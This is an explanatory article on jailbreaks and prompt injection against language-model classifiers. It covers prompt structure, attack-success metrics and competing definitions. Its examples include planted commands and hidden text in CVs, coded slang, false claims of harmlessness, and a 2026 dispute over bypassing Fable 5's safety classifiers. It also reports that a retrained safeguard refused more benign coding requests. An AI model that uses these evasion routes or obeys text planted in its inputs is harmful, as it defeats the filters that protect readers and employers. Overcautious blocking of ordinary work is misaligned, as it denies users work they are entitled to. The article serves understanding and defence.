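# Jailbreaks of language-model classifiers: what counts as one, and when safeguards are justified

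## How a language model is used as a classifier

A language-model classifier is a language model that receives a text and must return one of a fixed set of labels, or a score that other software turns into a label. It is the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text, and it writes by adding one token at a time. A developer turns it into a classifier by describing a sorting task in ordinary language and accepting only a few answers. Companies and researchers use these classifiers to detect abusive posts, spam and malicious code, to screen job applications, and to stop dangerous requests before another AI model answers them.

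Many people whose texts are classified would prefer one label to another, and some write to get the label they want. These attempts are often called jailbreaks, a term that comes from chatbots. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a prompt intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. A classifier's output is a label that its developer approved in advance, so the term does not fit classifiers exactly, and writers disagree about which attempts count as jailbreaks.

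### From prompt to label

The classifier prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, write it as three parts joined end to end:

P = [t; D; x]

Here t is the task instruction, D a set of labelled examples and x the text under judgment. Suppose a local newspaper wants to filter the comments under its articles. Its developer might fill in the parts like this:

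- t: "Decide whether the comment insults or threatens a person. Harsh criticism of ideas, companies or public bodies is fine. Answer REMOVE or ALLOW."
- D: "The council couldn't run a bath" (ALLOW); "Nobody asked you, Karen, crawl back under your bridge" (REMOVE).
- x: "Only a halfwit like Martin would put a cycle lane there."

The newspaper's software pastes these together and sends the model one continuous text that stops just where the answer should begin. The model computes its probabilities for what comes next. Say that REMOVE gets 0.62 and ALLOW 0.08, with the remaining 0.30 spread over words that nobody asked for, such as "The" or "This". The rule for choosing the label is

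y = argmax M(y | [t; D; x])

where M(y | [t; D; x]) is the probability that the model M assigns to label y after this prompt, and argmax means "whichever label makes that number largest". The comment gets REMOVE. He and colleagues also rescale the probabilities so that the labels' shares add up to one, which gives a confidence score, here 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.08), or about 0.89. Rescaling never changes which label wins, but it leaves the developer with a number to compare against a cut-off.

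The model outputs one word. Separate, ordinary software reads that word, hides the comment and puts it in a queue for a human moderator. The software could instead be set up to respond to the same word by permanently deleting the comment or suspending the account. That choice is made outside the model and the prompt, and how serious a wrong label is depends a good deal on it.

In practice, prompts vary from this pattern. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classifying texts without labelled examples, uses a multiple-choice format. The prompt gives the text and then the possible labels, each with a letter in front, and the model must reply with exactly one letter. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes a layout for chat models that puts the task, the classes and the answer format in the system message and the text in the user message. In *From Insight to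 Exploit* (2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues let the model answer in ordinary words, which they then map to a label. The model may also write out some reasoning before answering, in which case the label depends on the reasoning as well as on the prompt. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares this variant with direct answers.

The examples in D are optional. Researchers call a prompt with examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. In experiments by He and colleagues with 0 to 128 examples, small open models typically did best with 16 to 32, while the much larger DeepSeek V3.1 did best with none.

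Sometimes the model's reply is not a label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark collection of scanned documents, counts a reply as an error if software cannot parse it or if it names no category. On a benchmark, this only affects scoring, but in a live comment filter someone has to decide what happens to a comment when the reply is garbled. If the software publishes the comment, a garbled reply lets abuse through just as ALLOW would.

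### Who writes the text and what the label triggers

The same prompt design is used for quite different jobs. For attacks, the important difference between these jobs is whether the writer of the text being classified gains from a particular label.

Often the writer of a text has nothing to gain from how it is classified. A research group may sort biomedical articles by topic, or an archive may sort old scanned papers into letters, budgets and memos. The people who wrote these texts never expected a classifier and would not care about the label, which only decides where a document is filed. Errors still matter, but they are accidental. It is easy to misjudge which uses are of this kind, because material on a company's own servers may have come from outside. Customers wrote the messages in a support archive, for example, and they have a reason to care about the label if it sets the order in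 which they get refunds.

When a classifier screens material from outsiders, the people who submit it have an obvious reason to want a particular label. A spammer wants "not spam", a job applicant wants "suitable", and a seller of illegal goods wants the advertisement to stay up. He et al. chose negative reviews, toxic comments and illicit promotion as test tasks partly because people who post such material have strong incentives to escape detection. The label determines whether a message reaches an inbox or a candidate gets an interview, and a wrong label mostly harms whoever relied on the filter.

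A classifier can also monitor another AI model. Such a safety classifier checks users' requests, the model's answers, or both, and its label can stop the exchange. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early example from Meta, classifies requests and responses separately, using a prompt that lists and describes the forbidden categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that apply a policy the developer writes and supplies each time the classifier runs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead retrained versions of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model on artificial examples generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifier learns much of the task in training, and less of it is specified in the prompt.

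Someone who gets a dangerous request past a safety classifier must still get a useful answer from the model behind it, whereas a spam filter has failed as soon as spam reaches the inbox.

### Misses, false alarms and attack success

A label is wrong if it differs from the true label, which is the one a careful person would give after applying the stated criteria to the whole text. The stated criteria matter because a category's name can mislead. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* notes that "budget" in the scanned-document collection also covers requests for campaign contributions and check stubs. Even without an attacker, a model that receives only the word "budget" will label such documents differently from the people who labelled the collection.

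A miss is a violating text that the classifier passes, and a false alarm is an acceptable text that it flags. Suppose the newspaper receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 break the rules. The filter flags 90 of those and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of violating texts that it flags, is 90%. Its false alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even at that rate, a third of the comments in the moderator's queue (45 of 135) are harmless, because the newspaper receives nine times as many harmless comments as violating ones.

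The developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which a text counts as violating. With two labels, picking the more likely one amounts to a threshold of 0.5. If the newspaper lowers it to 0.3, the filter catches more abuse but also hides more innocent remarks. Models can also differ in their balance between the two errors without anyone having planned it. In He and colleagues' tests on illicit promotion, with no attack under way, the small model Llama 3.1 8B caught 95.7% of the violating texts and wrongly flagged 13.4% of the acceptable ones, while DeepSeek V3.1 caught 74.8% and wrongly flagged 6.5%. Which is the better filter depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

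For a safety classifier that sees every conversation of a popular chatbot, false alarms limit how low the threshold for flagging can be set. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the forerunner of the Claude-based system above, tried many combinations of thresholds and kept those that caught the most attacks while false alarms stayed under fixed ceilings. On one set of real multi-turn conversations, the guarded system could refuse at most half a percentage point more than an unguarded one. The newer system of Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 exchanges in a million. It keeps refusals down partly by using different thresholds at different stages. In one version, a classifier that needs little compute screened everything and passed roughly a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing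 time, but the user never notices it, so the developers could set that threshold low.

An attack shows up in these figures as lost recall. The attack success rate compares the same violating texts before and after an attacker has altered them:

attack success rate = clean recall − attacked recall

relative attack success rate = (clean recall − attacked recall) / clean recall

If the newspaper's filter catches 90% of abusive comments as people normally write them, and 60% once the writers have altered them, the attack success rate is 30 percentage points. The relative rate is 30 / 90, which means that the attack succeeded with one third of the comments that the filter would otherwise have caught. He and colleagues subtract from clean recall so that the attacker gets no credit for texts that the classifier would have missed anyway. This limits the score. If a filter catches only 74.8% of violations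 to begin with, no attack on it can score above 74.8 points. The relative rate corrects for that limit. The attack success rate can also be negative, when the alterations make texts easier to catch.

Published attack success rates may not be directly comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Sultana and colleagues attack only the texts that the classifier originally got right, and report the share that it then gets wrong. The result is often close to the relative rate, but the two can differ. Suppose the doctoring gets 33 of the newspaper's 90 caught comments past the filter, but accidentally makes it catch 3 of the 10 it used to miss. Recall falls from 90% to 60%, so the relative rate is 33%, while Sultana and colleagues' method gives 33 out of 90, or 37%. Both measures also cover only violating texts. A filter that flagged every comment would have an attack success rate of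 zero but would be useless, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### Evasion before and after language models

Evasion is any deliberate change to a text that makes a classifier miss it, and it is much older than language-model classifiers. NIST traces early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. One of the 2004 studies, *Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, reported that spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their emails and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and that they found new tricks whenever the filters caught up. The paper modelled this as a game in which the classifier's side wants correct labels and the adversary wants misses but loses something with every change to a message. A spammer stops editing when the edits would lose more than a delivered message is worth, and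 will not change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product. The same limit applies to anyone trying to get an insult past a comment filter, because the edited text must still be an insult.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two standard filters on messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. Filters of this type give each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, then add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. A spammer can therefore lower the total by adding words with negative weights. Lowd and Meek estimated that adding 150 words or fewer would get half of the blocked spam through either filter, even if the spammer had never tested a message on it. With test messages, 30 words were enough. Getting half of the blocked spam through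 is a relative attack success rate of one half, in the terms above. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them.

In such a filter, though, each word only adds or subtracts its weight. Training fixes the filter's task, deciding whether an email is spam, before the email arrives. The sentence "this message is not spam" in an email just adds five more weights to the total. A language-model classifier gets at least part of its task from the prompt, which also contains the text to be classified, written in the same language as the instructions. An outsider who writes that text can therefore try to change the task itself.

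Prompt injection is the placing of text in the material under judgment to change what the model does with it. *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as manipulating the data so that the application carries out a task of the attacker's choosing instead of the intended one. Injection overlaps with evasion but is not the same. A skilfully reworded spam message may evade a classifier without injection. Liu and colleagues mention a planted command that makes a translation program write a poem about pandas, which is injection even though there was nothing to evade. Hidden text in a CV that tells a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate is both injection and evasion if it works.

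The CV example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The name prompt injection dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fully prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data separate. David C argues that a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Chat models mark the developer's instructions as distinct from the user's text, and training can teach a model to give the instructions priority. Sultana and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted injection much better than Meta's Llama 3 70B, and they credit this kind of training. David C considers such measures useful for lowering the risk, but argues that they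 add a distinction the underlying technology does not make.

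## What "jailbreak" means when the output is a label

A jailbreak usually means getting a language model to produce something its developer wanted it to withhold. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines it as making a model "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour or the guardrails around it. The entry lists prompting tricks such as role-play, fiction, encoded text and conversations that escalate gradually. It also includes changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning it until it stops refusing.

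Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the prompting version into symbols. Let P_harm be a harmful prompt that a safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The attacker turns it into a new prompt P_j by some transformation T, and the model replies with R:

P_j = T(P_harm)

R = M(P_j)

The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P_harm) is true, meaning the reply does what the original prompt asked for. The judge never receives P_j, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the original intent is hard to recognise.

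P_harm has no counterpart in the newspaper's comment filter. A comment that calls Martin a halfwit contains no request that the model could refuse or that its reply could be compared with. The possible replies are REMOVE and ALLOW, and the developer wants the model to give both, each to the right comments. If the definition treats ALLOW as the output the developer wanted to withhold from this particular comment, then every miss counts as a jailbreak, including an ordinary mistake on an ordinary comment. To exclude such mistakes, the definition must add that somebody caused the mistake on purpose, and it then has little in common with the definition for chatbots.

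A classifier built on a chat model can literally refuse to label a vile comment, replying that it cannot help with such material. If the developer then rewords the instructions until the model gives a label, the label is REMOVE, so overcoming the refusal helps the filter do its job for the newspaper.

The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), doesn't clearly place these attacks either. It divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as image classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots, and lists evasion under predictive AI and jailbreaks under generative AI. A language-model classifier is a generative model doing a predictive job, so an attack on it could go under either. The glossary also defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. The primary user of a comment filter is the newspaper that runs it, and a commenter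 only supplies text that the newspaper's software passes on. An attack inside a comment is therefore closer to what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls a document or web page that the model later processes. Someone chatting with a guarded chatbot is a primary user, which may be why people who build safety classifiers talk about jailbreaks more readily than people who build spam filters.

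### Three rival definitions

There is no agreed definition of a classifier jailbreak. Writers use the word, or describe the same events under another name, in at least three ways:

- Broad definition: someone deliberately writes or alters a text to get a wrong label, and the classifier returns a wrong label.
- Instruction definition: a text makes the model do something other than follow the developer's instructions, and the label results from that.
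- Consequence definition: someone deliberately gets a text past the classifier, and real harm that the classifier was there to prevent gets through with it.

He et al. come close to the broad definition when they describe evasion attacks as inputs "intentionally crafted to elicit incorrect, safety-critical decisions". Under the broad definition, any method counts if it works, including misspellings, paraphrases, code words and planted commands. A deliberately provoked false alarm also counts, although it is not evasion in the strict sense. For example, if the filter receives a whole thread at once, a troll might write a reply that gets the innocent comment above it removed. The broad definition is the easiest to measure because an attack success rate requires only altered texts and their true labels, not evidence of how the alteration affected the model or what happened afterwards.

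The objection to this usage is that it gives an old practice a new name. Spammers who broke up suspicious words with punctuation in 2004 would have been jailbreaking spam filters. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) instead use "jailbreaking" for inducing a model to violate safety policies, and "evasion" for getting past safety classifiers by changing a text's formatting, script, word boundaries or language while preserving its meaning.

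The instruction definition identifies what is new about language-model classifiers. It is closest to Liu and colleagues' formal definition of prompt injection, in which the application carries out the attacker's task instead of the developer's. The attacker's task has its own instruction and data, but it may be the same kind of task as the original. For example, an attacker could keep the task as spam detection but have the model classify a different, innocent message.

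The instruction definition does not require the label to be wrong. Suppose a well-qualified applicant plants a command to approve her CV, the model follows it, and the employer should have approved her anyway. She has jailbroken the classifier under the instruction definition but not under the broad one. Conversely, a hateful post reworded until the filter misses it is not a jailbreak under the instruction definition, although it harms its readers as much as a post that got through by using a command.

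Anthropic applies the word "jailbroken" to classifiers in a post on redeploying its model Claude Fable 5. There it means that a user has fooled the classifiers and obtained a harmful answer they were supposed to stop. This usage is close to the consequence definition. Requiring a harmful output suits a safety classifier, because the model behind it may still refuse a request that gets through, but the requirement changes very little for a spam filter.

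Anthropic also sets its safety classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's account of the model's safeguards, this margin includes benign requests and some low-risk requests with both good and bad uses. A user who rewords one of the benign requests until it passes has deliberately evaded the classifier, but has not jailbroken it in the consequence sense. Public arguments about jailbreaks can depend on such differences. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) used the word to mean bypassing a restriction, while Anthropic denied that a researcher's demonstration had bypassed the classifiers at all, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026).

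The weakness of the consequence definition is that it sets no threshold for how much harm is required. Instructions for a weapon clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether an hour wasted interviewing an unsuitable candidate does.

### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

Two established terms cover much of the same ground. An adversarial example, in the NIST glossary, is a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. For text, Sultana and colleagues add that the altered sentence must preserve the original meaning. If f is the classifier, x the original text and x′ the altered one, the core of the idea is

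f(x) = true(x), true(x′) = true(x), f(x′) ≠ true(x′)

where true(x) is the true label of x. The classifier was right about the original, the alteration did not change the right answer, and the classifier is now wrong. Vassilev and colleagues give a very clean case from chatbots. An attacker replaces a forbidden word with a picture of it made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a question that it refuses in plain English. They put the distance in meaning between the two prompts at precisely zero.

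The formula requires the true label to stay the same, even if the meaning changes. A commenter who swaps one insult for another changes the meaning, but the comment still breaks the rule. Adding the word "not" is a small edit, but it may turn a threat into a reassurance and so change the true label. A filter's owner cares about the label. He and colleagues nevertheless require preserved meaning in their toxic-comment task, which is reasonable if the attacker wants to say one particular thing.

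An adversarial example also requires an original input, the x in the formula. If a dealer writes an advertisement in coded language from the first draft, there is no original. The broad definition still covers the advertisement because it requires only that the text be an attempt to get a wrong label.

Prompt injection concerns how the text affects the model. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024).

 

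He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself (reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). He adds that an attack is not prompt injection unless the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

These definitions give odd results when applied to classifiers. A classifier prompt [t; D; x] always joins the developer's t and D to an outsider's x, so every text, honest or not, meets Willison's condition. NIST's wording is more useful here because it requires the attack to exploit the joining. Jailbreaking in Willison's sense hardly applies to the comment filter, because the newspaper's rule about insults is in the prompt and not built into the model.

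Even with chatbots, specialists disagree about what to call an attack. Learn Prompting, a teaching site, recounts a discussion that began when Riley Goodside presented an invisible-text attack as a prompt injection. Pliny the Prompter, who is known for jailbreaking models, questioned whether it was one.

Text injected into a classifier's input can be divided into instructions and data. Instruction injection gives the model a command, such as to return a certain label. Data injection adds false or hidden content that the model will treat as evidence, such as a qualification in white type on a white page. Liu and colleagues let their attacker insert both. Only instruction injection clearly meets the instruction definition, because a model that treats a false qualification as real is still applying the developer's criteria.

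Injection and adversarial examples overlap. If a spammer adds a command to an otherwise unchanged advertisement, the advertisement is still spam, and a filter that now passes it satisfies the formula above. Sultana and colleagues treat the two as competing methods for practical reasons. They argue that injected commands are obvious to human readers, and that the attacker must know what question the developer asked the model to inject a fitting answer. They wanted altered texts that look natural and work whatever the question is.

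### Eight hard cases

A planted command that gets an abusive comment published is a jailbreak under all three definitions. The cases below are harder. In each one except the case with no valid label, the classifier returns the label the writer would prefer. The verdicts on the two CVs assume that someone can check the applicant's claims.

| Case | Broad | Instruction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
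| Honest but ambiguous post: a football fan tells a rival "you're dead on Saturday" | No: the fan was not trying to mislead the filter | No | No |
| Coded slang: a dealer advertises drugs in words that buyers understand and the model does not | Yes | No: the model applied the criteria and failed | Yes, if buyers see the advertisement |
| False statement of harmlessness: an abusive comment describes itself as friendly | Yes | Disputed: it is a claim, but may work like a command | Yes |
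| Hidden list of skills that the applicant has | No: "suitable" is correct | No | No |
| Hidden list of skills that the applicant lacks | Yes | No: it is false evidence, not a command | Yes, if a wasted interview is harm enough |
| Harmful matter buried in length: an illegal offer in the middle of a long, innocent article | Yes | No | Yes, if readers find the offer |
| No valid label: an abusive comment makes the model reply with something else | Only if the software then publishes the comment | Yes, if the comment diverted the model from its task | Only if the software then publishes the comment |
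| Gap in the criteria: a comment gives a councillor's home address without insult or threat | No: ALLOW is correct under the written rule | No | Yes, if harm follows |

The definitions agree only on the honest post and the true list of skills. The instruction definition is by far the narrowest. It clearly counts a case as a jailbreak only when the model abandons its task, so it leaves out coded slang and buried offers, the sort of thing a moderator would most want to catch. The number of jailbreaks a platform reports will therefore depend heavily on which definition it uses.

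He and colleagues tested both attacks, falsely stating that content is harmless and burying harmful matter. Burying sometimes relies on markup or layout that people hardly notice but that still affects the model. Under the consequence definition, an offer that no customer can find does no harm, so an advertiser has to hide the offer from the classifier while leaving it visible to buyers. The applicant who hides a list in a CV doesn't have this difficulty, because no human needs to read the list.

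Software that receives no valid label may send the comment to a moderator instead of publishing it. The abuse then stays off the site, but many such comments could overwhelm the moderator. None of the three definitions describes this harm well, but NIST has a separate category for it, availability breakdown, in which an attack keeps other people from getting timely and reliable use of a system.

The councillor's address shows why a gap in the criteria needs its own name. The newspaper told the model to decide whether a comment insults or threatens a person. The comment does neither, so a careful person applying that rule would also answer ALLOW. In an honest error, the label is wrong even though the writer wasn't trying to fool the classifier, and the developer can try clearer instructions or a better model. In a jailbreak, on the broad definition, the label is wrong because somebody worked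 to make it wrong, and the developer has to make the classifier harder to fool. When the criteria have a gap, the label is right under the rule, so the developer has to fix the rule. A classifier that is harder to fool would still let addresses through. The consequence definition groups jailbreaks with gaps, which is fair to the councillor but doesn't help the developer decide what to repair.

The line between a jailbreak and a gap is not always this clear. The newspaper's rule permits harsh criticism of companies. Suppose Martin runs a plumbing firm on his own, and a commenter who knows the rule calls the firm a halfwit. Careful people will disagree about whether the comment insults Martin or criticises a company. Until the newspaper decides, nobody can say whether the commenter fooled the classifier or found a gap.

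### Intent, true label and route

Most of the verdicts in the table depend on three questions. The first is whether someone wrote or changed the text on purpose to get a particular label. The second is whether a careful person would still give the text the label it deserved before the change. The third is whether the text affected the model other than as evidence for a label. The broad definition uses the first two questions, and the instruction definition uses the third. The consequence definition combines the first with a question about harm.

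Intent is hard to establish because it is not in the text. A dealer may use a code word to avoid the filter, or because all the customers use it. An applicant may download a CV template without noticing that its designer filled the margin with invisible keywords. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. In most of these, the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. A blurred logo may be a disguise or a careless copy. In a laboratory, researchers make the alterations themselves, so they know the intent.

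The two CVs raise a different problem with the true label. Suppose they are identical, including the hidden list, but only one applicant has the skills. A careful person who has only the text must give both the same label. If this person believes the list, both applicants are "suitable" and the classifier has made no mistake. If they discount the list because it was hidden from human readers, the honest applicant also loses credit for the listed skills. The table's distinction between the two rests only on facts that an interview might uncover but the classifier never had. A lie in plain sight would deceive a careful reader too, and most people would call it dishonesty rather than an attack on the software. Hiding the list makes the case look more like an attack, but it is hard to say where self-promotion in a CV ends and manipulation begins.

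Even when the text alone determines the correct label, checking thousands of altered texts is laborious, so researchers often use another model to do it. Sultana and colleagues had a language model score how similar each altered text was to its original. Llama 3 70B gave every pair either a 1 or 2, or a 6 and above, so they set the pass mark at 6. They compared an elaborate attack, in which several models analyse the classifier's decision and plan the rewriting, with a simpler one that gives a single model fixed instructions. Against Llama, the simpler attack succeeded more often on two collections of spam (74% against 64%, and 75% against 61%). But the researchers found that many of its texts were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, even though Llama had rated them as very similar. A spam message that has lost its offer may no longer be spam, in which case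 "not spam" is the correct label and the attack is wrongly counted as a success. With GPT-4o as attacker, checker and target, the simpler attack did worse on both collections. Llama's lenient scoring may have inflated the earlier result, though the change of target could also explain the difference.

The question about the route assumes that one can tell evidence from other influences. Evidence is anything a careful person would take into account when applying the criteria. A command to answer ALLOW is not evidence about whether a comment is insulting. A statement that the comment is harmless is harder to dismiss, because what writers say about their own words is sometimes good evidence. "He's my brother and he'll laugh at this" can turn an insult into banter. A woman who repeats the abuse someone shouted at her on a bus needs to explain that she is quoting, and a filter that ignored all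 such remarks would remove her comment. The false claim of friendliness is the same type of content as these remarks and differs only in being false.

The output also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A spam filter returns "not spam" whether it has obeyed a command planted in the message or followed its instructions and misjudged the message. By contrast, a translation program that writes a poem about pandas has plainly stopped translating. A developer can test the filter by replacing the planted command with one that asks for a word outside the list of labels. If the model returns that word, it follows commands placed in the text. If it doesn't, the original command may still have worked, since the model might follow a command to give a permitted answer but ignore one to give a strange answer. Developers don't have even this test when the text contains a false claim instead of a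 command. Changing "friendly" to "hostile" in the claim may well change the label, but it would also do so if the model were weighing the claim as evidence, as a careful person would.

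## When a request that slips past a safety classifier counts as a jailbreak

Under the consequence definition, a text jailbreaks a classifier only if getting past it results in real harm. The main real-world test of this definition so far is a June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Within days of the model's release, a well-known jailbreaker announced that its restrictions had been bypassed, researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards, and the US government forced it offline. Anthropic maintained that neither finding had exposed anything dangerous, and later proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks by their consequences.

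### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, because safety classifiers screened its conversations. When a classifier flagged a request in a sensitive area such as hacking or biology, the system sent it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

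Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5 and posted screenshots of its answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied the post showed a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said a true jailbreak must both get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models, and had not disabled the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources.

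This reply makes two arguments. If the classifiers worked as designed throughout, nobody jailbroke them under any of the three definitions, however useful the answers were. Usefulness matters only if a classifier passed something it should have stopped, and only the argument about usefulness depends on defining a jailbreak by its consequences.

Amazon's finding was harder to dismiss because Anthropic accepted that it got past the safeguards. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. By its account,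 the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". In a June 12 statement that Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. It then reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

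Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, went further than Anthropic and concluded that the model had worked as intended and that nobody had bypassed a guardrail. Anthropic had shown her the White House's report on the finding but, she said, was not paying her. According to the passages Willison reproduces, the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Defenders have to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and in her view a developer could not remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at fixing bugs.

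The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that does not cover other jailbreaks. The company also says that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it does not say how many more. Fixing a bypass that Anthropic considered almost harmless therefore led to more refusals for ordinary programmers.

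### The safety margin and the grades built on it

Anthropic called the Amazon finding borderline because the technique reached only into the safety margin. A follow-up post by Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water plant, helps attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use covers work that professional testers do with permission and criminals do without it, such as breaking into a system.
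- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools or models can already find.
- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and studying for a security certificate.

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and sometimes benign ones, and these make up the margin.

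A simplified example with numbers shows what the margin is for. Suppose the classifier gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1. Requests are really harmful from 0.7 upwards, but the developer blocks everything from 0.4 upwards, so the margin runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Now suppose a user finds a way of wording requests that lowers their scores by an amount d. A request with an original score of s gets through if

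s − d < 0.4

With d = 0.2, a harmless request that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.3 and passes. A harmful request that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.5, and the classifier still blocks it. To get any harmful request through, the wording must lower its score by more than 0.3, the width of the margin. Real attacks do not lower every score equally, but a wider margin still takes a stronger attack to cross. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch.

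Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes the ambiguous requests next to it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. On June 30, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor and said that nobody had yet found a universal one.

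It is hard to say whether a minor jailbreak involves a wrong label, because the correct label for a request in the margin depends on the stated criteria. If the criteria are whatever Anthropic has decided to block, a margin request that gets through is a miss. If the criteria concern harm, the label that let the request through was correct, and blocking it would have been a deliberate false alarm. In that case, a minor jailbreak does not count as a jailbreak even under the broad definition, which requires a wrong label.

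Anthropic can also move the margin. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to hold back the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August, it announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The new classifier still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology, but it lets through far more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. A patient who used a trick to get that question past the old classifier in July had carried out a minor jailbreak, but by mid-August the same patient could probably have asked it directly.

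### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic has since proposed a finer scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Software companies already use a comparable system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for flaws in programs. A CJS assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

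| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many different tasks does the same technique work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
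| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak may help only novice hackers but require expert prompting.

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. Anthropic lets assessors raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous by itself, such as a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unresolved ones.

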